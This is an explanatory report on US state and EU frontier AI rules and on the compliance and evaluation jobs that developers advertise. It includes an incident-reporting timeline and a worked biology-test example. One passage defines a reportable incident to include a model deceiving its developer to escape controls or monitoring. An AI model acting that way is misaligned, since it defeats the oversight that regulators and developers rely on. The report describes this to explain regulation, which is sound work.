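The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have created more demand for evaluators. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a duty to safety-test models before deployment to determine whether they created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* also lists a yearly independent audit.

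In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her first counter-proposal was almost a copy of SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and legislators then negotiated some stricter measures back in. She signed the original bill after legislators agreed to replace most of it. According to the law firm Wiley, legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and the second chamber passed it on 11 March. Hochul signed it later that month.

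The final text, published by the New York State Senate, contains neither the testing duty nor the audit. It also has no whistleblower section, although a National Law Review summary of the earlier text lists a ban on retaliation. Risk staff in New York will have to rely on the state's general labour law for protection.

New York's law still goes further than SB 53 in several ways. California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" the ten topics, while New York requires one that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A company that wrote only general statements for California may need its evaluators and security staff to add specifics, each of which is another commitment the company could violate. A company that publishes one framework for every state will probably write it to New York's standard.

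New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and major owners, and identifies three people who can answer official questions. The company must renew it every two years, or earlier if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. The company also pays a share of the cost of DIGIT, the state office that implements the law. Operating without a current statement can cost $1,000 a day.

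Registration began shortly before the law's start date. On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced that registration would start in November, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). The portal opened on schedule, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. The state may act against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how, The Paypers reported.

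Most of this is work for lawyers and finance staff, but the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use also need evaluators. New York's guidance requires these summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review. A company can use another schedule only if DIGIT agrees, whereas in California it can set its own.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, and $3 million for each later one. DIGIT can also write rules that add reporting requirements, such as what a company must disclose after an incident. The workload could grow without a new law, and companies need someone to follow the office's rules. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that SB 53 has no such limit, so it may reach developers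 outside California. The difference will matter little for a model available across the United States.

### Illinois: a yearly audit of compliance

Illinois's SB 315 combines most of the California and New York duties. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, includes California's whistleblower protections but not its rules on proof and legal fees. It requires a disclosure statement, as New York does, but the company must renew it every year. It also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, which gives engineers or documentation staff a small extra task.

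The main addition is a yearly audit. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, a company must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. This is the only such expertise requirement in the three laws, and the developer's own testers need no particular qualifications. An accounting firm with little expertise of its own could qualify if it had worked with such specialists before.

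The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the part of the Act that covers frameworks, transparency reports, quarterly summaries and misleading statements. The report must list any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority to implement the rules. It also names the people who worked on the audit and explains the audit's methods and how the auditor handled conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

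The Act requires an audit of compliance, although DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) refers in its headline to third-party audits of AI models. In the earlier example, an auditor would find that the company had tested the wrong version and would report a deviation. If the company had instead tested the right version, it might have scored 35%, below the 40% that triggers a review. The auditor could then find full compliance even if the test was too easy or 40% was a dangerously high threshold, because the company chose both. The Act calls for the auditor to recommend better ways of ensuring compliance, but not better thresholds.

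The audit comes closer to judging safety when it checks whether a company misled the public about catastrophic risk, because the auditor may have to assess whether the company's tests supported its statements. That takes technical knowledge, which may be one reason for the expertise requirement. But a reasonable statement made in good faith would pass, so the auditor would not have to decide whether the model was safe.

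Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as part of a wider shift from self-reporting to independent verification. The shift is real but narrow, because the auditor checks whether the company followed commitments it wrote itself.

The audit also creates work inside the company. Staff have to collect evidence and give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on company premises and can restrict note-taking, so security staff will have to supervise the visits. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Lawyers will have to decide what to redact. The company must keep the full report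 for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

### One theft under four rule sets

Incident reporting deadlines differ more than any other part of the four rule sets. California allows developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident. New York allows 72 hours from when a developer determines that one has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so, and Illinois allows 72 hours from reasonable belief. All three states also require a developer to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

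The EU's Code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm, counted from when a signatory learns that its model was involved. A first report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A company that has not signed the Code must instead follow the AI Act's rule to report without undue delay.

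The definitions differ too. In the three states, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The other three kinds of incident are harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deciding whether a model's behaviour meets that definition would need an evaluator's judgement more than a lawyer's.

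Suppose thieves copy the weights of a new frontier model. Its developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, has signed the Code, and offers the model in the EU and all three states. Its security team discovers the theft on Monday 5 April 2027. The EU's five-day period has already begun, but the company owes the states no incident report because, as far as it knows, nobody has been hurt. The earlier version of New York's law listed the theft of weights as reportable in itself, according to National Law Review.

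At 10:00 on Friday 9 April, police tell the company that the thieves used the model to break into the control system of a factory in Belgium, causing an accident that killed a worker. They have found the stolen weights on a seized computer, and they believe that an accomplice with another copy is planning a second attack. The company now has these reports to make:

| Due | Rule set | Recipient | What the company must send | Staff |
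|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 10 April, 10:00 | All three states | Police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction | Warning of the imminent risk | Incident lead, security, lawyer |
| Saturday 10 April | EU | AI Office | First report on the theft | Security, regulatory affairs, evaluators |
| Monday 12 April, 10:00 | New York | DIGIT | Incident report | Incident response, model safety, security, legal |
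| Monday 12 April, 10:00 | Illinois | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Incident report | The same team |
| Monday 19 April | EU | AI Office | First report on the death | Security, regulatory affairs, evaluators |
| Saturday 24 April | California | Office of Emergency Services | Incident report | The same team as for New York |
| Saturday 8 May | EU | AI Office | Update, if the incident is unresolved | Regulatory affairs, evaluators |

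The staff listed for New York come from National Law Review's compliance guide, and the other entries in that column are inferences from the tasks. The company could cover the theft and the death in one report to the AI Office on 10 April, since it would know about both by then. Infobae notes that the warning to the police would not replace the report to New York.

The state reports are short. They give the date, why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and a plain statement of what happened. California and New York also ask whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The company may amend a report when it learns more. The EU report requires more detail, including the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause, though a signatory can say what it does not yet know. The signatory then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and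 a final report within 60 days after that.

With four reports due by 10:00 on Monday, the company needs people on call who can quickly decide whether the facts are sufficient for a reasonable belief. Police evidence probably would be, but an anonymous email claiming the same thing might not be. National Law Review recommends naming backup staff, recording when the company learned each fact and who assessed it, and practising with a simulated incident. A company that planned only for California's 15-day deadline would need less preparation.

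If the thieves had seriously and irreversibly disrupted a power station, the first EU report would be due on Sunday 11 April. If the worker had survived with serious injuries, the EU deadline for reporting the harm would be 24 April, the same day as California's. Both laws have a 15-day limit, but California's applies to every critical safety incident, while the EU's applies only to the least urgent category.

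The theft also raises the question of whether the company had kept its promises to protect model weights. The states' public records laws do not require them to release incident reports, but officials may share the reports with other government bodies. A security engineer in California who knew about a neglected safeguard could report it to the Attorney General. If the company had broken its framework, California and New York could each seek up to $1 million for a first violation, even if it had filed every report on time. Illinois could not seek a penalty for breaking the framework until 2028, when its framework duty begins.

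## Which jobs have developers advertised to meet these rules?

Since May 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have advertised about 30 jobs that involve AI regulation, compliance or safety documents. Lawyers make up the largest group. At least seven of the advertisements name the EU AI Act, and two of those also name SB 53. Most of the others concern security, privacy, online content or the company's own safety policy. These figures exclude Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, which may have advertised similar jobs.

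### Running a compliance programme

Anthropic's *AI Compliance Officer* matches the rules most closely. The company was advertising the Dublin job by early May 2026. The officer is responsible for the programme for complying with the EU AI Act and other frontier AI rules that apply to Anthropic, and reports to the Head of Integrity and Compliance.

Much of the work involves controls, which are routine steps a company takes to follow a rule. For example, to help meet SB 53's 30-day deadline for publishing framework changes, a control might require anyone who edits the framework to tell a named person the same day. The compliance officer would record that control, link it to the law and periodically test whether people follow it. Anthropic also expects the officer to run some second-line controls directly, review documents meant for regulators, log contacts with them and prepare for inspections.

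Anthropic requires experience with a compliance programme in a regulated industry such as finance, medical devices or telecoms. It prefers applicants who know how companies develop and evaluate AI systems, but accepts a non-technical background. None of the listed duties involves testing a model. The officer may start alone, since the advertisement mentions building "a small team as the program scales".

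In July 2025, Anthropic was advertising a broader job in Dublin, *Regulatory Programs Manager*, which combined AI regulation with privacy, content moderation, online safety and copyright. The manager would maintain all compliance documents, perform risk assessments and handle questions from companies that build on Anthropic's models. By June 2026, Anthropic was looking for a separate specialist in content moderation rules, in the same department as the compliance officer. The company seems to have split one broad job into narrower ones, which suggests the work had grown.

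OpenAI's *Senior Legal Program Manager* (2025), posted on 30 May, lists duties that match Anthropic's July advertisement almost sentence by sentence. Both companies wanted someone to build systems for tracking legal requirements and to coordinate responses to investigations. Anthropic named the EU AI Act, while OpenAI referred only to "evolving global regulatory frameworks". A search for the law's name would miss OpenAI's advertisement, so the count of seven is a minimum.

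Other compliance jobs mainly concern security. OpenAI's *GRC Program Manager, Audit & Controls* (governance, risk and compliance), seen in November 2026, is in the Security department. OpenAI mentions standards such as SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP, which customers and US government agencies use to judge whether a supplier protects its data, but names no frontier AI law. The manager will build a common system that links each control to its owner, its evidence and the rules it serves. OpenAI could later add the state laws to such a system without advertising another job.

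In June 2026, OpenAI advertised for a *GRC Program Manager, Product and Customer Trust* to check that its public claims about security and user data are true. SB 53's ban on misleading statements calls for the same kind of checking on catastrophic risk, but the advertisement does not mention catastrophic risk. In January 2026, Anthropic advertised a similar security job that involved earning certifications from independent assessors.

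xAI has advertised for a *Privacy (EMEA) & Governance Risk Compliance Lead*, a job that combines privacy with general compliance. The listing gives the EU AI Act and the EU's and California's privacy laws as examples of rules to follow. The Act also covers many AI systems that are not frontier models, so a mention of it does not by itself show that a job involves the duties for the most capable models. xAI's *Security Engineer* job combines technical security work with monitoring regulation and overseeing audits.

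### Lawyers who write the filings

In April 2026, Anthropic was advertising in Dublin for a *Regulatory Counsel, Content & Frontier AI Regulation*. The lawyer leads on online content laws, such as the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. On frontier AI, they support Anthropic's dealings with the AI Office, including notifications and requests for information, while a colleague called "Frontier AI Regulatory Counsel" handles the underlying legal positions.

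The duties in the American equivalent match the rules more closely. Anthropic's *Regulatory Counsel, AI Regulation, US*, seen in August 2026, makes one lawyer responsible for published safety and transparency frameworks, model documentation and incident reporting, which correspond to the main documents that SB 53 requires. Anthropic prefers applicants who have worked with SB 53, comparable state laws, or the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, and who have some familiarity with model evaluation. The lawyer has to take a question from a first reading of the statute to a finished document, so the job includes some work that a compliance programme manager might otherwise do. Neither this advertisement nor the one for the compliance officer mentions the New York or Illinois law by name.

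An earlier advertisement from January 2026, Anthropic's *Regulatory Counsel*, covered AI rules worldwide and named no particular law.

OpenAI's closest legal job is *Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance*, listed in August 2026. The lawyer is the main expert on the EU AI Act and the British and European online safety laws, and designs the controls that product teams follow. As in Anthropic's Dublin job, frontier AI is only part of the work.

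Two other OpenAI jobs deal mainly with proposed laws. The *Sr. Counsel, AI Policy / Regulation* (2025) develops the company's positions on them and also helps it comply with new AI rules. The *Counsel, AI Policy* analyses proposed laws but does not run a compliance programme.

The remaining legal jobs have weaker links to the frontier AI rules:

- Anthropic's *Policy Counsel, EMEA* combines legal work with public policy.
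- Anthropic's *Safety & Security Counsel, EMEA* (2026) and its San Francisco counterpart, Anthropic's *Safety & Security Counsel*, advise on misuse, safeguards and security incidents.
- Anthropic also sought a lawyer to manage investigations by regulators and Congress.
- Anthropic's *Frontier Counsel* advises researchers on matters such as acquiring data.
- SpaceXSI's *Product Counsel*, apparently under a newer name for xAI, covers AI along with privacy, copyright and advertising law.

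### Managing launches and safety documents

Some advertisements describe work that the laws require without mentioning the laws. Anthropic's advertisement for a *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy*, seen in July 2026, is for someone to run the operations behind the company's own safety policy. The manager records which obligations each model triggers, manages risk reports through evaluation and review to publication, and gathers the safeguards and security reviews before a launch. They also track Anthropic's commitments, including how often it must run evaluations. This could help Anthropic find a missed test before it became a violation of SB 53, if the framework it publishes under that law contains the same commitments.

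An earlier version of Anthropic's advertisement sought a "pragmatic generalist". The July version asks for at least eight years of running compliance or governance programmes in which a missed step had serious external consequences. The manager must also be able to read a technical evaluation report and turn it into a short memo for decision-makers. The advertised role is now much closer to a compliance job, although it concerns a policy that Anthropic wrote for itself.

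OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* (June 2026) does similar work in its Safety Systems team. The manager tracks safety reviews and tables of risks from early launch planning until after the release, and runs the incident management processes. OpenAI asks for a technical background and knowledge of content moderation, but mentions no frontier AI law. Records of who accepted which risk would still help the company answer a regulator's questions.

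Google DeepMind's listing *Senior Standards and Governance Manager, DeepMind* (2026), posted in July, is for someone with ten years of experience in public policy, communications or government affairs. The manager turns outside rules and standards into launch and compliance practices, oversees the procedures for government tests of models, and helps define what outside auditors should be able to see. Google names no particular law in the listing. Anthropic advertised a comparable policy job in March 2026, naming the EU AI Act and asking for a strong understanding of evaluation methods.

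### Testers and the law

The testing advertisements show little sign of the rules. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*, seen in May 2026, is for engineers who design and build measurements of severe risk. The team covers all four risks that the Code's signatories must always consider, as well as the use of AI to automate AI research. This overlap may come from Google's own safety framework, since the advertisement doesn't mention any law or code. Google also says the job depends more on a general ability to assess risks than on specialist knowledge of one of them. A team of only such engineers would struggle to meet the Code's Appendix 3.4.

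Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, FSF Risk Modeling and Governance, DeepMind* (August 2026) matches the rules more closely. The scientist helps set the thresholds in Google's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), writes updates to it, judges whether safeguards are adequate and writes safety reports for publication. Most of these tasks help produce documents that California and the EU now require, but Google mentions neither jurisdiction. It asks for a doctorate or equivalent experience, plus three years of research in frontier AI safety or governance. Someone with that record would probably meet at least one of the Code's indicative qualifications, although Google might well have asked for the same things without the Code.

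OpenAI's Preparedness team measures dangerous capabilities and works on safeguards. Of its job listings, *Data Scientist, Preparedness* describes the team as guided by the company's own Preparedness Framework, and *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* lists the team's tasks as measurement, mitigation and coordination.

Developers may leave legal requirements out of testers' job descriptions because testers follow the company's framework and can perform a required evaluation even if the description doesn't mention the law.

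### How many jobs of each kind

The table lists the jobs with the fullest descriptions. The column for laws covers the EU AI Act and the state frontier laws.

| Kind | Employer and job | Seen or posted | Place | Annual pay | Law named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | OpenAI, Sr. Counsel, AI Policy / Regulation | October 2025 | Seattle or remote in the US | $330,000 | None |
| Legal | Anthropic, Regulatory Counsel | January 2026 | San Francisco, New York or Washington | $265,000–320,000 | None |
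| Legal | Anthropic, Regulatory Counsel, Content & Frontier AI Regulation | April 2026 | Dublin | €280,000–350,000 | EU AI Act |
| Legal | OpenAI, Counsel, AI Policy | June 2026 | San Francisco or Washington | $248,000–275,000 | None |
| Legal | OpenAI, Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance | August 2026 | San Francisco | $330,000–366,000 | EU AI Act |
| Legal | Anthropic, Regulatory Counsel, AI Regulation, US | August 2026 | San Francisco or New York | $335,000–385,000 | EU AI Act, SB 53 |
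| Compliance programme | OpenAI, Senior Legal Program Manager | May 2025 | San Francisco | Not given | None |
| Compliance programme | Anthropic, Regulatory Programs Manager | July 2025 | Dublin | €190,000–200,000 | EU AI Act |
| Compliance programme | Anthropic, AI Compliance Officer | May 2026 | Dublin | €200,000–255,000 | EU AI Act, SB 53 |
| Compliance programme | OpenAI, GRC, Product and Customer Trust | June 2026 | San Francisco | $216,000–252,000 | None |
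| Compliance programme | OpenAI, GRC, Audit & Controls | November 2026 | San Francisco | $216,000–252,000 | None |
| Documents and programme management | OpenAI, Program Manager, Safety | June 2026 | San Francisco | $162,000–240,000 | None |
| Documents and programme management | Anthropic, Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy | July 2026 | San Francisco or New York | $190,000–235,000 | None |
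| Documents and programme management | Google DeepMind, Senior Standards and Governance Manager | July 2026 | London or Washington | $228,000–248,000 (US) | None |
| Testing and risk research | Google DeepMind, Research Engineer | May 2026 | London | Not given | None |
| Testing and risk research | Google DeepMind, Research Scientist | August 2026 | London | $207,000–300,000 (US) | None |

Lawyers are expensive. In Dublin, the lawyer's pay range starts €25,000 above the top of the compliance officer's.

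Counting every job and merging obvious reposts gives these totals:

| Kind | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Total | Known to name a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 8 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| Compliance programme | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Documents and programme management | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Testing and risk research | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The testing row lists only examples, because developers hire many testers for reasons unrelated to the rules, so it can't be used to tell whether they want more lawyers than testers. The other rows are also incomplete, and a zero means only that this set contains no such job. Google in particular may hire its lawyers through its main legal department.

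Of the 26 jobs in the first three rows, only the AI Compliance Officer and the US Regulatory Counsel are mainly about complying with AI regulation and name both the EU and Californian laws. Both jobs are at Anthropic, so these findings depend heavily on how one company writes its advertisements.

### Why the counts are unreliable

Job boards can list the same job more than once. ZipRecruiter dated Anthropic's *AI Compliance Officer* (2026) 12 June, then showed it again with the date 12 July, and an identical listing followed on 12 August. All three have the same reference number, so a monthly count of new advertisements would have included one job three times. Anthropic may have been struggling to fill the post, but the board could equally have been renewing its listings automatically. The earlier Responsible Scaling Policy job also appeared as a repost on a job board in February 2026.

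It is not always clear whether two advertisements are for the same job. Google DeepMind's *Governance Manager, Frontier AI Safety and Policy, DeepMind*, seen in August 2026, has almost the same duties as the senior post advertised in July, and both were offered in London and Washington. The August post asks for seven years of experience instead of ten and pays $188,000 to $205,000 in the United States. Google may have wanted two people, or it may have failed to fill the senior post and tried again at a lower grade. The totals include both posts as separate jobs.

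A company may close a job advertisement without hiring anyone. By July 2026, Anthropic was no longer accepting applications for its general Regulatory Counsel job. It could have hired someone, dropped the job or replaced it with the more specialised ones. OpenAI advertised for a senior counsel on AI policy in October 2025. According to its June 2026 advertisement for a more junior lawyer, that lawyer would report to "our Senior Counsel of AI Policy". This suggests OpenAI filled the senior post, unless someone already held the title.

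Job board labels can also be misleading. AI Safety Careers' *AI Compliance Jobs* listed 157 active roles in May 2026. Four of the first 20 entries came from OpenAI or xAI, and none of those four involved running a compliance programme. Two were security engineering jobs at OpenAI, one was an OpenAI grant programme, and one paid $45 to $100 an hour to label legal and compliance data for training xAI's models.

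Searches by skill have a similar problem. hotfix.jobs lists "Model Evaluation" as a skill for Anthropic's US Regulatory Counsel, although Anthropic only prefers some familiarity with it. A count of evaluation jobs based on that label would include this legal role. Job boards can also get locations wrong. One listed OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance* as remote and worldwide, but OpenAI wants the lawyer in its San Francisco office three days a week.

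Advertisements can also understate demand. Google DeepMind's single Research Engineer advertisement was for two people. The "Frontier AI Regulatory Counsel" mentioned in Anthropic's Dublin advertisement may have joined without a public advertisement, or may be an existing lawyer with new duties. In 2024, before any of these laws applied, Anthropic advertised for a *Risk Manager, Responsible Scaling Team* and an *Evaluations Manager, Responsible Scaling Team*, and people in such jobs could take on legal duties without a new post. Developers also pay outside law firms, whose extra hours don't appear on developers' careers pages.

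## How does a compliance role differ from a research evaluation role?

A research evaluator and a compliance officer may work from the same test result, but the evaluator asks how much to trust the measurement, while the officer asks whether the company can prove that it met its obligations. Several job advertisements combine the two roles.

### What developers want from research evaluators

OpenAI's job posting *Researcher, Preparedness* (January 2026) is for someone to "own the scientific validity" of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. The researcher starts from a realistic account of how someone could cause harm and designs a test around it, including the data, the scoring rules and guidance on where to set a threshold. They also maintain older tests, which can stop giving useful results without anyone noticing, for example when the answers leak into a newer model's training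 data.

Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)*, seen in August 2025, leans more towards engineering. RSP stands for the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The engineer builds systems that can run thousands of variants of a test, and connects Claude to new tools to draw out its best performance. In one past project, the team cut an evaluation's running time from days to minutes. Applicants don't need AI research experience or knowledge of a particular risk, because the engineers work alongside biologists and other specialists and build tools for them.

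Google DeepMind's Research Engineer job on frontier risk, which the company advertised again in July 2026, is closer to academic work. The company wants new methods for measuring risk before and after safeguards are in place, and prefers applicants with a doctorate and papers at major machine learning conferences. The engineer should also choose the work that yields the most information for the computing power and time available. A compliance officer has less freedom to do this, because the company may have promised in its framework to run a test that would provide little new information.

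The most senior of these jobs is OpenAI's Head of Preparedness, which the company advertised in December 2025 for $555,000 a year plus equity, according to Fortune (2025). The person in this role leads a small team and is responsible for tests, the threat models behind them, and safeguards. OpenAI also expects them to make sure that results inform launch decisions, and to revise the Preparedness Framework as risks, capabilities or "external expectations" change. Those expectations presumably include regulators', so the head of this research team also does some compliance work.

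### The two jobs side by side

The table compares Anthropic's AI Compliance Officer role with OpenAI's Researcher, Preparedness role. The last column gives the basis for each role's entry, with compliance first. "Inference" means the employer does not state the point directly.

| | AI Compliance Officer | Researcher, Preparedness | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Can the company defend its compliance to regulators, auditors and its board? | What can the model do, and is the measurement valid? | Anthropic; OpenAI |
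| What the person produces | Policies, controls, staff training, a log of contacts with regulators | Tests, datasets, scoring rules, capability reports | Anthropic; OpenAI |
| Who reads it | Regulators, auditors, executives, the board | Executives deciding on a launch, and the public through system cards | Anthropic; OpenAI |
| What counts as good work | Each control matches a legal duty and works when someone checks it | A test reflects a real threat and stays reliable | Inference; OpenAI |
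| Reporting line | Head of Integrity and Compliance | Preparedness team, in the Safety Systems department | Anthropic; OpenAI |
| Deadlines | Filing dates, regular checks of controls, inspections | Model launches | Inference; inference |
| Qualifications | Has run a compliance programme in a regulated industry | Machine learning engineering or another technical field relevant to AI risk | Anthropic; OpenAI |
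| Annual pay | €200,000–255,000 in Dublin | $310,000–460,000 plus equity in San Francisco | Anthropic; OpenAI |
| Freedom to publish | Little, since most of the material is confidential | Some, if the company approves | Inference; inference |

The pay row compares different companies, cities and currencies, so it is less conclusive than it looks. OpenAI's San Francisco jobs allow a better comparison. In November 2026, OpenAI offered $380,000 to $500,000 for its *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* job. Even the lowest salary was $128,000 above the highest for its *GRC Program Manager, Audit & Controls*, advertised at the same time. The research job is mostly about building safeguards, but it belongs to the same Preparedness team as the evaluators. Its pay had also risen quickly, from a range of $295,000 to $445,000 in February. That month, OpenAI offered $162,000 to $180,000 for a *Compliance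 Program Manager* (2026) in its Legal department.

Researchers earn much more than the staff who run compliance programmes, but compliance lawyers are an exception. OpenAI's senior counsel for AI and product compliance earns about as much as many researchers, though the job requires a law degree and a licence to practise in California.

That gap does not hold everywhere. Google DeepMind's Research Engineer job pays $174,000 to $253,000 in the United States, plus equity and a target bonus of 15%. The company's Senior Standards and Governance Manager, a job that involves no testing, starts at $228,000. Seniority probably explains much of this, since Google asks the manager for twice as many years of experience. At Anthropic, the highest figure for a tester is far above any compliance salary. A job board's copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* lists $320,000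 to $850,000, a range too wide to show much about what a typical hire earns.

The employers say little about publishing. Google describes publishing papers as part of the work of its research-focused engineers in general, while OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention it in the evaluation jobs above. Anthropic has said that over 80% of past participants in its Fellows programme, which pays people a stipend to do safety research with its mentors, produced papers. Fellows do not work to launch deadlines, so this is weak evidence about what a staff evaluator may publish. Evaluators also have a reason to withhold some results, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could let someone repeat it.

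### One biology test, seen from both jobs

The numbers in this example are invented. A company tests a new model on 200 questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. Thirty people with internet access but no biology training average 40%. The model scores 46%, six points above this novice baseline. The company's published framework requires extra safeguards for any model that "beats the novice baseline by 10 points or more".

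The researcher first checks whether the six-point gap is real. The model answered 92 of the 200 questions correctly, but its score would vary on a different set of equally hard questions, with a standard error of √(0.46 × 0.54 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. If the novices' individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of their average is 12 / √30, or about 2.2 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, a simplification because everyone answered the same questions, the standard error of the gap is √(3.5² + 2.2²), or about 4.1 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 14 points, so the model may be no better than the novices, or it may be well over the threshold. With the same gap, the researcher would need about 550 questions for the interval to exclude zero.

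Next, the researcher asks whether the testers did enough to draw out the model's abilities. They read the transcripts and find that the model refused to answer 30 questions, which the scoring program marked as wrong. It got 92 of the other 170 right, or 54%. The researcher reruns the test on a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and it answers 108 of 200 correctly, also 54%. The gap is now 14 points, with an interval from about 6 to 22.

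It is harder to tell whether the test predicts harm. Written questions measure knowledge, and someone who knows a procedure may still fail at it in a laboratory. A better test might have novices carry out a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills, some with the model's help and others with only the internet. That could take months, so before a launch the researcher would more likely report that the model knows more than the novices, and explain that this is only weak evidence about whether it would help someone cause harm.

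The compliance officer starts by determining how the 10-point threshold applies. The measured gap is below 10 points when the model scores 46% and above 10 when it scores 54%, but the framework does not specify whether the threshold applies to the measured gap or to one end of the interval. Even the 46% result requires extra safeguards if the company acts whenever the upper end passes 10, and even the 54% result requires none if it waits until the lower end does. Someone with authority has to choose an interpretation and write it down, ideally before anyone knows which one would delay the launch.

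A compliance officer asks who approved the conclusion and whether the framework gave that person the authority to do so. They also check which version of the framework applied that day and whether it promised a test without refusals. The Code of Practice makes the version easier to trace. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Safety and Security chapter, every framework update must include a version number, a date and an explanation of the change.

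Finally, the officer asks where the record is. The company should keep both runs, because nobody could later reconstruct why the team repeated the test from the 54% run alone, and a transparency report based only on the 46% run may mislead the public. According to the Code's recitals, information leading up to a serious incident is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of the incident. Researchers who rerun tests many times a day can easily lose or overwrite results by accident.

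Either person could be satisfied with a run while the other had good reason not to be. The 46% run could have a complete file, the right signature and a correct reference to the framework, and still be a bad test. The 54% run could be an excellent test whose only records are on one researcher's laptop.

### Where the division breaks down

In this example the two jobs are easy to separate because the company has already decided what to test. The EU rules make them harder to separate. Under the Code, a testing team should have research-level expertise, and the recitals say that signatories will often need to use at least the state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Nobody can judge from a checklist whether a test is state of the art, and a test that met the standard last year may not meet it now. A company therefore needs researchers in order to comply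 with the Code, and some of their work is compliance work whatever their job title.

OpenAI's job advertisements show that the two roles overlap. In one, OpenAI expects its Preparedness researchers to produce "auditable artifacts", such as capability reports and material for system cards, that leadership can trust during launches. The other, for *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, had closed by August 2026 and describes the duties in the same words. OpenAI does not mention a legal duty in either advertisement, but a regulator could ask for the same documents. The Preparedness team also maintains OpenAI's framework, so the people who measure a model help decide what the measurements mean.

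Other jobs fall between testing and compliance:

- Anthropic's *Research Operations, External Artifacts*, seen in August 2026, is for someone to manage the company's risk reports. They coordinate dozens of researchers, catch risk claims that contradict each other, and push back when a safety argument does not hold together. They also check that the reports match the system cards and the Responsible Scaling Policy.
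- OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager*, also seen in August 2026, is for an expert in biology or chemistry who decides how models should respond to risky scientific requests. The manager's classification of risks feeds into training data and evaluation benchmarks, so a policy decision partly determines what the tests measure.
- An OpenAI specialist in biosafety red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) has to explain technical judgements about risk to legal, policy and product staff, as well as to executives.

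In the example above, the Research Operations specialist is the person most likely to be involved. They would probably notice that a draft report gives 46% while an internal document gives 54%, and would know enough to ask why. Anthropic requires candidates to be able to read tables of evaluation results and spot gaps in a technical argument, but not to design a test. The job pays $260,000 to $310,000, which is more than Anthropic offers the programme manager for its Responsible Scaling Policy but less than the top of the research engineer's range. An earlier advertisement for the programme manager job, copied on a job board, offered up to $285,000, which is $50,000 more than the July 2026 version. Two advertisements are not enough to show why the figure fell.

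### Should one team do both?

The main argument for keeping the jobs apart is that people who want a model released should not be the only ones who decide whether its risks are acceptable. Staff in these roles work under pressure to release. Anthropic wants its Responsible Scaling Policy manager to keep evaluations and approvals on track "against an accelerating model launch cadence", and OpenAI wants a Head of Preparedness who can deliver on tight timelines. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the OpenAI role would be "a stressful job", according to Fortune. In the biology example, the person responsible for launching on time has a reason to prefer the reading of "10 points" that requires no extra safeguards, and could choose it in good faith because the framework supports either reading.

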